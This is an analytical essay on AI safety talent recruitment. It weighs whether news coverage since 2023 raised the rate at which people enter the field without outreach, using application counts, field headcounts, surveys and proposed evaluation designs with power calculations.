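The participants had lived through the news coverage of 2023, and the text on experts' fears repeated some of it, including the pause letter and its best-known signatories. Yet 80% of those who read that text said it had made them more concerned. They may have said so only to be polite. If they meant it, either they had missed the original news or its effect had faded, and outreach could usefully repeat it.

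Even the favourable reading gives recruiters only limited reason for optimism. If the effect of months of front-page news had partly worn off by the end of 2024, the effect of three minutes of reading probably will too. Someone who became moderately concerned only after hearing about AI risk a second time is also unlikely to be among the few who would change careers because of it.

### Finding out that there is work to do

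News coverage only sometimes teaches people that the field exists. In September 2026 a central figure in the story was a safety researcher, so an attentive reader could learn that the job exists. A reader who followed the fight over OpenAI's board mainly as a contest for control of the company would have learned much less. The polls described above measure concern about AI and opinions on regulating it, so they don't show whether a worried student knows that anyone is hiring.

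The news may do even less to convince people that they could contribute. It presents AI risk as a problem for governments and companies to solve, and the public seems to agree. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. In Quinnipiac's, 86% wanted companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. These views are sensible, but they give a physics student no reason to think that AI safety needs physicists.

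Distrust may also keep people who know about the risk from entering the field. Quinnipiac found that 74% of adults had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, yet Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* notes that people who work on alignment often do so inside those companies. A reader who has learned from the news that the companies are reckless may not want to apply to one. Few such readers seem to have joined protests instead. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, has said that its protests are often very small because people who truly understand the issue "tend to not like protesting".

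Anyone who knows the field exists can now easily find courses and job listings by searching or asking a chatbot, but it is harder to get an introduction to a researcher or detailed comments on a first project. John Sherman started from a magazine article, but he already had television skills to use in his new work. Wilson's pilot was a project for a BlueDot course, and Wilson credits the course's facilitators with making it far better and thanks BlueDot for its choice of readings. Outreach gave Wilson guidance and perhaps some of the persuasion as well.

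## Are more people arriving without being recruited?

Applicant counts from training programmes show that far more people are trying to get into the AI safety field than in 2022. It is hard to find out how many of them would have come if nobody had recruited them.

### Applications to MATS

MATS is a fellowship in which aspiring AI safety researchers work under an experienced mentor for about three months. Rocket, Gil and colleagues (2023), who ran it, reported 461 applicants for summer 2023. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* (2026) gives 2,210 for summer 2026, so the number grew about 1.7-fold a year on average.

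| Round | Applications |
|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | 461 |
| Winter 2023–24 | 429 |
| Summer 2024 | 1,184 |
| Winter 2024–25 | 878 |
| Summer 2025 | 1,454 |
| Winter 2025–26 | 1,296 |
| Summer 2026 | 2,210 |

MATS applications fell slightly in the winter round that followed the 2023 extinction statement, though MATS had also cut its stipend from $40 to $30 an hour and knew of one person the cut had deterred. The big increase came in summer 2024, in a year when public concern fell to its lowest point in YouGov's polls. If the 2023 news caused this increase, the effect took about a year to appear.

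Such a delay is plausible. MATS told applicants that it ideally wanted research experience and as much knowledge of AI safety as BlueDot's alignment course provides, and someone who first became worried in spring 2023 would have needed time to gain both. But anyone who gained that knowledge from the course had been through outreach before applying to MATS.

There may have been an earlier jump in applications. According to MATS's *Summer 2022*, the first full-scale round had 31 fellows. MATS accepted about a third of applicants that year, so probably around 90 people applied. Applications rose roughly fivefold by summer 2023, after ChatGPT and the pause letter had both come out. However, summer 2022 was also the first time anyone could apply, and a little-known programme can easily grow fivefold in a year.

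The latest increase may partly reflect a change in what MATS counts. In 2026 all applicants began with a general form, which MATS said should take one to two hours, and the 2,210 applicants counted are those who completed it. In 2023 most mentors set their own demanding questions for applicants, and Rocket and colleagues accepted that this would discourage some promising people.

Ryan Kidd, MATS's co-executive director, said on a January 2026 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, that about 4 or 5% of the people who sent in the initial form in a recent round got a place, compared with 6.5 to 7% of those who went on to apply to particular mentors. If he meant the summer 2025 round, and its 1,454 applications include only finished ones, between about 1,900 and 2,500 people sent in the initial form. In that case, interest might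 not have grown at all by summer 2026. Chatbots may also have inflated the numbers by making forms quicker to fill in. MATS (2026) found that its selection process implicitly penalised applications with signs of AI-written text.

Some of the growth came from applicants at doctoral level, whose number rose from about 240 to 390 between summer 2024 and summer 2025, while the number at bachelor's level stayed at about 520. Undergraduate groups are unlikely to account for that increase. The news may have been reaching researchers whom outreach had missed, but MATS had also said that it wanted to do more outreach to experienced people, which may also have contributed.

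### A trial of wider advertising

MATS advertised its summer 2023 round more widely than earlier ones, with a Twitter post and a mention on Robert Miles's YouTube and TikTok channels. In early May 2023, MATS wrote that it had expected the average quality of applicants to drop somewhat, but had "yet to see a massive influx of applicants from these sources". It was also advertising more to AI safety student groups, because these groups had been growing.

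Applications were still open when MATS wrote this, and one post and a few mentions are a small trial. But Miles's audience was already interested in AI risk, and they heard about a specific programme. A newspaper article about extinction reaches more people, but few of them are qualified, and it probably doesn't mention MATS. News coverage therefore probably sent few people directly to a demanding research fellowship, although it could have started some on a longer route there.

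### BlueDot's growth before it advertised

BlueDot's courses require less of applicants, so the news should affect them sooner. BlueDot Impact's *About us* lists 400 participants in 2022, 900 people trained in 2023, 3,500 in 2024 and over 10,000 by 2026. The last figure is a running total, but it is unclear whether the 2023 and 2024 figures are too. Those two figures are also hard to reconcile with *Who we are*, written around the start of 2024, which counts over 2,000 graduates of the AI safety courses since 2022.

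BlueDot's growth in 2023 is the best evidence here for the sceptical claim. The number of participants seems to have at least doubled that year, even though BlueDot relied entirely on word of mouth at the start of 2023 and the paid campaigns it has described began in March 2024.

Part of this increase came from offering more places. BlueDot added a course on AI governance and a biosecurity pilot with 100 participants, and by the end of the year it could launch a course every month instead of every four or five months. We can't tell from participant counts whether interest surged or the new places met demand that already existed. Word of mouth also comes partly from earlier outreach. BlueDot estimated that over 100 local groups were using its curriculum, and a student who heard about the course from one of them arrived with the help of outreach.

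Applications to BlueDot later grew even faster than those to MATS. Kidd (2025), in *Ryan Kidd's Quick takes*, cited a BlueDot figure that they grew 4.7-fold a year. BlueDot was advertising by then, and Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that this was probably the reason.

### How many people work in the field

Applications measure interest, but p0 is about people who enter the field. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) estimates that the field had about 1,100 full-time equivalents (two people working half time count as one), up from about 400 in 2022. Technical staff grew from 300 to 600, and non-technical staff, in areas such as policy and advocacy, grew from 100 to 500.

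McAleese listed organisations, looked at their team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work, and intuitively estimated the size of each. To estimate the totals for past years, McAleese assumed that every organisation had always been as large as it was in 2025. Google DeepMind therefore adds 30 safety researchers to the total for 2010, the year it was founded, and anyone Anthropic hired after ChatGPT's release counts as having been there since 2021. The curve shows when today's organisations began, but it can't show whether existing ones started hiring faster in 2023.

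Adding up McAleese's lists by founding year gives the following:

| Founded in | Technical staff in 2025 | Non-technical staff in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 20 | 15 |
| 2021 | 110 | 26 |
| 2022 | 117 | 41 |
| 2023 | 136 | 88 |
| 2024 | 83 | 96 |

McAleese estimates that the technical field began growing faster around 2020, well before ChatGPT, and the table shows no break in the trend at 2023. The UK government's AI Security Institute has 50 of the 136 technical staff in the 2023 row. Without it, the 2023 total would be lower than those for 2021 and 2022.

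Non-technical growth does speed up around 2023. Nearly half of the 184 non-technical staff in the last two rows work for three government bodies: the European AI Office, the AI Security Institute, and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Public attention probably helped create some of these jobs. If so, it raised p0 in a way that has little to do with students worrying about AI, since a civil servant can move into a new AI safety office without any contact with outreach.

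The rise from 400 to 1,100 probably overstates the growth, because the 2025 list includes more organisations. McAleese also assumed in the 2022 estimate that each organisation began with one person and grew steadily. Applying the 2025 list and method to 2022 gives about 680 staff, of whom 390 were technical and 290 non-technical. The field would then have grown 1.6 times in three years instead of 2.75 times, and its non-technical part 1.7 times instead of fivefold. The true growth is probably between these estimates, because many organisations were smaller in 2022 than in 2025.

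The newer total may be too low. One commenter noticed that McAleese had raised all the estimates for past years since the 2022 version, as if McAleese kept discovering people who had been in the field for years. The commenter estimated that if this pattern continued, the true figure for 2025 would be 50 to 100% higher. McAleese replied that the longer list and the new assumption about size could explain the revisions, but acknowledged that the count could miss many people who work on safety only some of the time.

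These omissions matter for p0. A professor who reads about the risk and assigns part of a university lab to work on it has entered the field without help, but does not appear on a list of AI safety organisations. McAleese found over 300 researchers using the tag "AI governance" on Google Scholar, up from 45 in 2022. Some of them may have entered the field unaided, though a researcher can also add a fashionable tag without changing what they work on.

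McAleese's 2022 model predicted 484 technical staff for 2025, and the new count was 604. The gap could mean that the field grew faster than the earlier trend, but the longer list could account for all of it.

### Why more applicants need not mean a higher p0

The baseline entry rate concerns people whom outreach never reaches, but the applicants counted above applied to programmes that were recruiting increasingly hard. BlueDot raised $5 million in 2024 and $25 million in 2025. By January 2026 MATS had sponsored The Cognitive Revolution, the machine learning conference NeurIPS and several other venues, and by June it was advertising on an academic mailing list (MATS, 2026). Kidd described this as the start of MATS's marketing, although MATS had made modest efforts in 2023, and expected it to keep applications growing.

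Pay and prestige rose too. MATS's stipend explains little of the growth up to summer 2026, since it rose only from $4,800 a month in winter 2023–24 to the $5,000 that MATS (2026) was offering for autumn 2026. It went up to $6,400 for the winter 2027 round, too late to affect these figures. The jobs fellows hope to get afterwards are a stronger attraction. Kidd estimated that a junior software engineer joining a leading AI company might earn about $350,000, and that safety staff there are paid at the same rates as other staff. Many MATS mentors work at these companies, so someone who mainly wants a job at one has a good reason to apply, whatever they think about extinction.

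The number of programmes has also grown. More than 200 people have been through Anthropic's own fellowship since early 2025, and Kidd named seven other programmes for would-be researchers. MATS encourages people to gain experience at one of these first, such as SPAR, which offers research projects, or ARENA, a technical boot camp. One person might therefore take a BlueDot course, attend ARENA, and apply to both MATS and Anthropic, and so be counted in four organisations' application figures. MATS removes duplicates within a round but counts people again if they apply in a later one, and in autumn 2026 it moved from two rounds a year to three.

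In September 2025, Kidd reported that applications to MATS were growing by 70% a year and asked whether this was the growth rate of AI safety. Two months later, Kidd's *AI safety undervalues founders* put annual growth at 1.8 times for applications but only 1.25 times for researchers working in the field. Applications can therefore grow quickly while the number of people entering the field each year hardly changes, especially if there are few openings.

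Even a count of unaided applicants would need careful interpretation, because here too the number and the share can move in opposite directions. If 100 of the 461 applicants in summer 2023 and 300 of the 2,210 in summer 2026 had come unaided, the number would have tripled, which would suggest a higher p0, but the share would have fallen from 22% to 14%.

### How applicants heard

Programmes could learn more by asking applicants how they heard about them, as BlueDot does. BlueDot Impact's *Learnings from advertising on LinkedIn, Twitter, Politico (AI Governance)* reports that the August 2024 round of its AI governance course received over 1,100 applications, and that about 15% of the people accepted had come through paid marketing. The other 85% did not necessarily arrive without outreach, because referrals and unpaid publicity, which BlueDot had previously relied on, can be outreach too.

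The answers can also be vague, as when many applicants said only that they had heard about a course "from LinkedIn", which could mean an advert, a friend's post or one of BlueDot's own. For *What do applicants mean when they say they come from LinkedIn?*, Jones (2024) sent a follow-up survey to people who had given that answer over three months in 2024, and attributed at least 32% of their applications to BlueDot's standard paid adverts. Without the survey, BlueDot could easily have assumed those people found the course themselves. Earlier data are weaker still. In *Getting good people retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)*, a review of that course, Jones (2024) wrote that BlueDot had not collected good data on its advertising and that too few people had come from paid adverts to analyse.

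MATS tagged the links it sent to the academic mailing list so it could tell which visitors came from there. But a tag, like BlueDot's question, shows only how someone found the programme. A person who started worrying about AI because of the extinction statement in 2023 and clicked on an advert a year later is credited to the advert. Someone who learned everything from a student group and then typed in the web address appears to have come unaided.

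It would help if programmes asked people separately what first led them to take AI risk seriously and how they found the programme, using the same wording every year. If more people said that the news convinced them and that they found the programme by searching for themselves, p0 would probably have risen. The answers would still miss anyone who went straight from a newspaper article to a job at the AI Security Institute, because they would never have filled in a programme's form.

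## What do people in the field say brought them in, and how far can that be trusted?

Application forms collect answers from people on their way into the field. Coefficient Giving, the funder where Asya works, also surveyed people already in it, in 2020 and again in 2023, about what brought them there. Asya published results from the second survey in March 2026.

### The Coefficient Giving survey

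The 2023 results cover 329 people who worked on global catastrophic risks or seemed fairly likely to. They included employees of AI companies, staff at technical, policy and field-building organisations, and promising people early in their careers. Respondents answered an open-ended question about the four most important influences on their current career path. Some gave answers such as "my partner" or "inherent curiosity", but 60% still named at least one programme or organisation that Asya's team was funding.

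| Influence named among the top four | Respondents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| University groups | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| Effective altruism conferences | 38 | 12% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |
| Writing by William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism | 17 | 5% |
| LessWrong | 12 | 4% |
| MATS | 6 | 2% |
| BlueDot's online AI safety course | 5 | 2% |

The result is more convincing because the question was open-ended, so respondents had to think of each programme themselves. But they knew who was asking, and Asya acknowledges that this may have brought funded programmes to mind. Asya also acknowledges that Coefficient Giving found some respondents through field-building organisations. Those organisations are unlikely to know many people who entered the field without help.

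Even a perfect sample of people in the field would leave out everyone who met a university group and then did something else. Suppose a quarter of entrants had belonged to a group. If groups had reached 1% of the students who might have taken up this work, members were about 33 times as likely to enter as other students. If groups had reached 10%, members were three times as likely, and if they had reached 25%, members were no more likely to enter than other students. The last case is more plausible when the comparison is with students who were already worried about AI, since they tend to look for a group. The low figures for MATS and BlueDot are just as hard to interpret, because few people had been through either programme by then.

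The survey is even weaker evidence about p0 after 2023, because it mainly captured influences from 2020 to 2022. Someone who chose this career in 2021 could not have been responding to ChatGPT or the extinction statement. Asya warns against treating the figures as current, and thinks people now more often come across AI safety directly instead of through effective altruism. If Coefficient Giving repeated the survey with the same questions and found respondents in the same way, it could at least compare the new results with those from 2023.

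### An important influence need not be a necessary one

Julian Hazell, who works on AI governance at Coefficient Giving, told Asya that a grant from Coefficient Giving and a fellowship at GovAI, a research centre for AI policy, had been very important to his career. But he added that he "probably would've eventually found my way into AI governance work regardless". The grant and fellowship made him useful much sooner. Someone like Hazell could truthfully name both among their top four influences, and so count towards the 60%, even with a p0 close to 1.

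Catherine Brewer, a colleague of Hazell's, guessed that having people around Oxford who were already thinking about AI safety had sped things up by perhaps six months. Six months is under 2% of a 30-year career, but 10% of the time available if the most important work has to be done in the next five years. The value of speeding people up therefore depends heavily on how soon powerful AI arrives.

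Max Nadeau's story suggests a larger effect on recruitment. In high school, he decided that human-level AI was coming and that it was important for it to go well, but he didn't know anyone was working on this. At Harvard he met people who were, and he calls that connection "really counterfactual". A student today might learn from the news that such work exists, but Nadeau's contacts also led to a retreat, where someone offered him a job as a teaching assistant at a machine learning bootcamp. That led to an internship and eventually a job at Coefficient Giving.

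Marius Hobbhahn was already doing AI safety work on a grant when he joined MATS in early 2023, so MATS did not recruit him to the field. Someone had given him a copy of *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book on the dangers of advanced AI, in his first week at university in 2015, and he trained in machine learning to prepare for safety work. Yet he says that Apollo Research, the organisation he founded to test AI models for deception, "definitely wouldn't exist without MATS". Counting only the extra people MATS brought into the field would miss any such effect. Hobbhahn is well placed to know that he would not have founded Apollo without MATS, but less able to judge whether someone else would have founded something similar.

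### Where people first heard

The Effective Altruism Survey, which has polled people in the movement since 2014, asks the narrower question of where they first heard of effective altruism. In 2024, 17.9% said a personal contact, 15.8% said 80,000 Hours, and 12.7% said a book, article or blog post. The researchers also read 1,196 written answers and judged that active outreach, such as an advert or a student group, had played a part in 31.2% of them. In another 24%, people had come across something effective altruists had made, such as a book, without anyone directly promoting it to them. The remaining 44.8% involved neither.

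The share of people who would come without outreach could be higher or lower than 44.8%. The researchers included people who had heard from a friend in this figure, but a student group might have recruited the friend. Some of those who saw an advert would soon have heard of the movement anyway. Also, the question is about effective altruism, which many people join without ever working on AI.

Even unfavorable news coverage brings in a few people. Of the 65 respondents who first heard of the movement through a specific article, three mentioned coverage of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX or its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, whose fraud badly embarrassed the movement. Only Peter Singer's essay *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* had more mentions, with six.

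The answers also depend on how researchers find their respondents. When the researchers left out people who had reached the survey through 80,000 Hours, the share who had first heard of effective altruism from 80,000 Hours fell from 15.8% to 11.5%. *Empirical data on how teenagers hear about EA* reports on 63 British teenagers surveyed through Leaf, an organisation that runs courses for teenagers on doing good, and Leaf was one of their most common answers. Coefficient Giving's 60% would probably also be lower if it had found its respondents another way, though it is hard to say by how much.

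News plays a larger role in more recent evidence. Kairos, which runs the SPAR research programme and supports university groups, reported in 2026 that many of its applicants said recent events had triggered their interest in AI safety. Its examples were an incident at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic at first withheld from general release because it was so good at hacking. Kairos gave no count, and its evidence covers only people who went on to apply to a programme. Still, the news seems to have persuaded these applicants as a student group might have in 2019.

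### What participants think they would have done instead

Some programmes ask participants what they would have done otherwise. When MATS asked its winter 2023–24 fellows, 24% said they might have done independent alignment research without a mentor, and 21% said they might have taken a job unrelated to alignment at a technology company. Fellows could give more than one answer. The first group would have been in the field that winter anyway, so MATS mostly steered their work, but it may have recruited some of the second group.

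In 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four rounds, and 72 of them (46%) replied. Of these, 78% said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. This figure is hard to use because it combines the two answers, and "possibly" could apply to almost any publication. It also concerns publications, most commonly LessWrong posts, and someone who would not have written a particular post might still have entered the field.

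The same survey found that 30% of alumni would have taken part without a stipend. Thomas-Walters (2026), an evaluation specialist new to AI safety, audited 17 training programmes in *Do AI safety talent programmes work* and considers this possibly the most significant finding in MATS's report. People keen enough to do three months of unpaid research are the most likely to have found another way into the field, so MATS may be choosing people who would have succeeded anyway and counting their success as its own effect.

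MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025, and 123 responded. Asked how MATS had helped them, 32 mentioned better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. In its written summary, MATS says alumni named skills less often than connections and credentials, but its own counts contradict this. The employment figures look unreliable too. MATS counts all 18 respondents from one recent round as working at a leading AI company, and 94% of them as also working at an AI safety organisation. MATS describes the survey as evidence about the upper bound of its impact, because engaged and successful alumni are the most likely to reply. Even if the answers are accurate, a CV, connections and a reference mostly help people who have already decided to enter the field.

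ARENA, the technical boot camp, asked its 26 participants in June 2026 how long it would have taken them to learn the material alone. Their average estimate was 9.6 weeks, compared with five weeks on the course. By that measure, ARENA saved them about a month on average, although one participant said its main benefit was the structure and motivation for the learning "to actually happen". Six participants finished the course with a confirmed full-time job in AI safety, but ARENA reports that all six had received their offers before it began, so those offers did not result from the course.

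Economists have tested how well people can guess what would have happened to them under different circumstances. In *Can Business Owners Form Accurate Counterfactuals*, McKenzie studied a business plan competition run as an experiment, with prizes averaging $50,000. Winners and losers estimated how likely they would have been to run a firm, and how large it would have been, if their result had been reversed. The losers were reasonably accurate about how much a prize would have raised their chance of running a firm, but the winners overestimated how much the prize had helped their firms survive and grow. Jakiela reported more encouraging results from a trial of support for young people in Africa, where participants had "remarkably accurate beliefs" about how it affected their choice of occupation.

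So self-reports have some value, but participants may well exaggerate how much a programme helped them. AI safety fellows also face a harder task than McKenzie's entrepreneurs. To say whether they would be in the field without MATS, they have to guess whether another fellowship would have taken them and whether events like those of September 2026 would have kept them interested.

BlueDot avoided some of this guesswork by checking what people had written in their applications before the course. Kairos relies on weaker evidence. It identified around 80 people who had taken full-time jobs at core AI safety organisations after its programmes, and believes it was mainly responsible for a large fraction of these hires, partly because many of the people had taken part in no other AI safety programme. But someone who got what they needed from Kairos had no reason to try another programme, and might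 have joined one if Kairos had not existed.

### Following the people who were turned away

A better way to find out what would have happened to participants without the programme is to look at similar people who did not take part. None of the 17 programmes that Thomas-Walters audited had published such a comparison, although all score their applicants, keep their contact details and reject most of them.

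Thomas-Walters suggests comparing applicants who scored just above a programme's cut-off with those who scored just below it. If the two groups' scores are nearly the same, a large difference in their later careers is probably due to the programme. Economists call the full version a regression discontinuity design, which tests for a sudden jump in outcomes at the cut-off while allowing for higher scorers' tendency to do better anyway. Thomas-Walters would measure whether people work full time on AI safety 18 months after the decision, which researchers can often check on LinkedIn without a survey. Programmes would need applicants' consent or another legal basis for using their data, and they should publish their definition of success before anyone looks at the results.

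Some evidence suggests that scores near the cut-off are not very informative. Thomas-Walters cites a senior researcher who rated 60 junior AI safety researchers early on and again later. The average rating hardly changed, but the changes in individual ratings had a standard deviation of 1.37 points on a ten-point scale. The two people who turned out best were first rated "somewhat above average" and "below average".

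Two smaller programmes outside the audit have tried something similar. Leaf's *Lessons from two years of talent search pilots* describes a 2023 residential fellowship that drew 755 applications. Three months later, Leaf compared the people it had accepted with those it had narrowly rejected, adjusting for differences between them. It found some benefits, but fewer than it had hoped for given the cost, and decided to stop prioritising residential programmes. Leaf then became enthusiastic about its online courses, partly because most participants reported changing their career plans. But it reported no comparison group for those courses, so it may have returned to the kind of evidence that had made its earlier work look better than it was.

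Future Academy, a fellowship for people planning high-impact careers, surveyed its 30 best rejected applicants. Of the 14 who replied, 10 had done nothing similar instead. This suggests the fellowship gave people something they would not have found elsewhere, but with 16 replies missing, the share of all 30 who did nothing similar could be anywhere from 33% (if all 16 found something similar) to 87% (if none did).

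Application records can sometimes replace surveys that ask people to imagine what they would otherwise have done. In a later report, Leaf checked the 43 graduates it had referred to a programme called Non-Trivial and found that 20 had not applied there independently, though some of them might have done so later. The other 23 had applied and been rejected, but got in after doing well at Leaf.

Ryan Kidd of MATS replied to Thomas-Walters that MATS mainly aims to get people into AI safety careers as fast as possible, and doesn't need to be the reason they are hired. Thomas-Walters answered that the same comparison could measure this speedup, since how long someone takes to find their first job is easy to observe. It would show whether MATS gets people into jobs two months or two years sooner, which Hazell's "eventually" doesn't specify.

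Someone who selects participants for ML4Good, which runs AI safety boot camps, raised another objection. This commenter thought the best three of 15 participants often have more impact than the other 12 combined, and a comparison at the cut-off leaves those three out. When a different commenter raised a similar worry, Thomas-Walters replied that outstanding applicants are also the most likely to enter the field unaided. That is a good answer about who enters the field, but a weaker one if the best participants do something much more valuable because of the programme, as Hobbhahn says he did.

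A lottery among borderline applicants would make the comparison fairer, because chance alone would decide who got in. Kidd doubts that MATS could do this. Its mentors volunteer their time and choose their own fellows, the most important results take 6 to 18 months to appear, and he expects artificial general intelligence within a few years. These are reasonable objections to randomising places, but not to looking up what happened to past applicants.

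### How many people a test needs

A study has to be large enough to distinguish a real effect from chance. The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it exists (the study's power) and a 5% chance of reporting one if it does not (the significance level). With equal numbers of reached and unreached people, each group needs about

n = [1.96·√(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84·√(p1(1 − p1) + p0(1 − p0))]² / (p1 − p0)²

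where p is the average of p1 and p0. The difference between the rates is squared, so halving it makes the required number roughly four times as large.

| Share in the field with the programme | Share without it | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30% | 93 |
| 50% | 40% | 388 |
| 2% | 0.4% | about 730 |
| 2% | 1% | about 2,300 |
| 2% | 1.2% | about 3,900 |

The first two rows might describe a research fellowship. If MATS set aside 20 places a round for a lottery among 40 borderline applicants, it would reach 93 people in each group after five rounds, or less than two years at three rounds a year. The last results would come 18 months later. Smaller programmes would have to pool their data. A regression discontinuity study would need considerably more people than a lottery, because it has to separate the effect of the programme from the effect of having a higher score.

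The last three rows are closer to an introductory talk or a short reading group, where hardly anyone enters the field whether or not they attend. The organisers would have to follow thousands of people for years to observe a few dozen careers, and some of those people would be hard to trace. News coverage makes the task harder. In the earlier made-up example, it raised p0 from 0.4% to 1.2% while p1 stayed at 2%, which alone would increase the number needed in each group from about 730 to about 3,900.

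Kairos plans to put more effort into starting student groups at top universities, and it could run a trial by drawing lots to decide which campuses get one first. The campuses still waiting would be the controls. But students on one campus share lecturers and friends, so following 200 of them provides less information than following 200 students at different universities. If this doubled the number of students needed to distinguish 2% from 1%, Kairos would need about 4,600 in each arm, or 23 campuses starting early and 23 starting late.

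Kairos would also have to know which students at the later campuses would have joined a group. It could open a sign-up list at every campus, but the list would itself be a mild form of outreach. Without a list, it would have to follow all the students. If one student in 20 joins a group and the other 19 each have a 0.1% chance of entering the field, doubling the joiners' chance from 1% to 2% raises the overall rate by only 0.05 percentage points. Detecting that would take more than 100,000 students in each arm.

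None of these trials would show whether outreach has become less valuable since 2022, because that requires comparing its effect then with its effect now. Suppose a fellowship used to raise the share of applicants working in the field from 30% to 50%, but now raises it only from 40% to 50%. Confirming that the effect had halved would take about 750 people in each of four groups: accepted and rejected applicants from before and after AI risk became mainstream news.

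Old application records could partly substitute for an admissions lottery, since nobody can go back and run one in 2021. BlueDot Impact received 450 applications for its 2022 course and made 342 offers, so it could look up the 108 people it turned away and compare them with those it accepted. That comparison could detect a gap of about 14 percentage points in the share now working on AI safety. The rejected applicants were probably weaker on average, so the gap would tend to exaggerate the course's effect. They also had less than a year before ChatGPT came out, so only data from earlier rounds could give a clean estimate of p0 before the news.

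Another approach is to compare people by when they first heard about AI risk. MATS asked its 2026 applicants how long they had been engaged with AI safety and which courses, programmes and organisations they had been involved with, according to its paper *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking*. MATS could use the answers to check whether people who became interested after 2022 more often applied without having taken a course. It would have to compare everyone at the same stage, say 18 months after they first became interested, because someone who heard about AI risk in 2019 has had years longer to take a course. Anyone still applying seven years later is also unusually persistent, and the data don't include people who lost interest in the meantime.

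## If more people want to join, is one more recruit worth less?

Suppose a student group persuades a chemist to apply for an AI safety fellowship, and she gets the last place. Her research there is worth 1 on some scale. If she hadn't applied, the fellowship would have taken the next person on its list, whose research would have been worth 0.8. The group has added only 0.2, even though she would never have entered the field without it. If asked, she would truthfully say that she wouldn't have come without the group, but her answer wouldn't show how much the next person would have contributed.

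The loss is smaller if the displaced applicant stays in the field. Someone who narrowly misses a place at one fellowship may win one at another and displace a third person, and so on until somebody leaves the field. If that last person's research would have been worth 0.3, the field gains 0.7. The value of an extra recruit therefore depends on how good the people turned away by the whole field are, and one programme's acceptance rate is only a rough guide to that.

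### Applicants per place

MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025, so the number of applicants per place rose from 3 to about 23. The 2025 figure counts everyone who submitted the first form. Competition may have eased slightly since then. MATS's *Summer 2025* reports 98 fellows, and MATS's *Summer 2026* reports 120 for the next summer, when 2,210 people completed the first form, or about 18 per place.

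Kidd's growth rates from November 2025 suggest that jobs are also getting scarcer relative to applicants. If applications grow by a factor of 1.8 each year, there will be 5.8 times as many after three years. If the number of working researchers grows by a factor of 1.25 each year, both that number and the number of new jobs per year will roughly double over the same period. Ten applicants per opening would then become thirty. But MATS applications may have stopped growing. If the 98 fellows in summer 2025 were 4.3% of the people who sent in the first form, about 2,280 people applied, slightly more than in summer 2026. If applications stayed level for three years while the field kept growing, ten applicants per opening would become about five.

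In autumn 2022, two months before ChatGPT came out, one applicant left a cybersecurity job to retrain for alignment research. Safety organisations later wrote in rejection emails that 400 to 700 people had applied for each job. The applicant found it hard to justify continuing, because it seemed obvious that other talented people would take the job instead.

Fellowships can also leave people waiting for jobs instead of for training. In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a review of the evidence on hiring, Zurek (2026) expected 2,000 to 2,500 people to complete research fellowships in 2026. McAleese counted about 1,100 full-time equivalents in the whole field in 2025. If the field grew by a quarter, it would add about 275 jobs, enough for roughly one graduate in eight. Allowing for departures, employers missing from the count and people who complete two fellowships would improve those odds,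 but probably not enough for most graduates to find jobs. MATS reports that 75% of its pre-2026 alumni now work in the field, so people from less prestigious programmes may be finding it much harder to get work.

But Zurek found that many fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for. If a programme leaves places empty because too few applicants meet its standard, a recruit who meets it doesn't displace anyone. A low acceptance rate can therefore result from either too many good applicants or too few.

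### What one more applicant adds

In an October 2025 model of AI safety career advice, the value of one more applicant depends heavily on how much applicants vary in talent. Employers have a fixed number of jobs and give them to the best applicants. One more applicant makes a difference only if they are good enough to get a job, and even then they add only the difference between their work and that of the person they displace.

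That gap is modest if talent is "light-tailed", meaning that no candidate is far ahead of the rest. It can be large if talent is "heavy-tailed", meaning that a few people are worth many times the average. The table applies the model to ten jobs, with the average applicant's value set to 1. It uses an exponential distribution for light tails and a Fréchet distribution with a shape parameter of 2 for heavy ones.

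| Talent | Applicants | Average value of those hired | Gain when an extra applicant is hired | Expected gain from one extra applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light-tailed | 100 | 3.3 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Light-tailed | 300 | 4.4 | 1.0 | 0.03 |
| Heavy-tailed | 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 0.18 |
| Heavy-tailed | 300 | 6.1 | 3.1 | 0.10 |

Tripling the number of applicants cuts the expected gain from one more applicant by two thirds if talent is light-tailed, and by about 40% if it is heavy-tailed. A group that took full credit for each recruit who found a job would overstate its contribution three- or fourfold with light tails and twofold with heavy tails. With heavy tails, though, a recruit who is hired adds more when more people apply, because beating 300 people is a better sign of exceptional ability than beating 100.

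Nobody has measured which case applies. The ML4Good selector who thought that a few participants often outdo all the others combined was describing something like heavy tails. But people who run programmes remember their best participants, and one person's impression is weak evidence about the distribution.

The model also assumes that employers can see exactly how good each applicant is. Zurek points out that even the best assessments predict job performance only moderately well, and that staff who receive thousands of applications have little time for each. The worse the selection, the less an additional applicant adds. If fellowships chose applicants at random, one more average applicant would add nothing, however much talent varied.

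### The cost of failed attempts

The argument so far assumes that an unsuccessful application costs nothing. The October 2025 model includes a cost, using the example of Alice, a software engineer in her mid-thirties who gives about a tenth of her income to charity. She has saved enough to spend six months looking for a job in AI safety. If she doesn't find one, she loses six months' pay, and charities lose what she would have donated from it.

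With 30 applicants for each job, there are 29 failures for every success, so encouraging one more typical applicant like Alice does good only if a success adds more than 29 times as much good as a failure loses. If each failed attempt means $9,000 less in donations, a success would have to add more than $261,000 worth of good beyond what the displaced person would have done. Several years of a very good researcher's work might be worth that, but a small improvement on the next person in line probably would not be.

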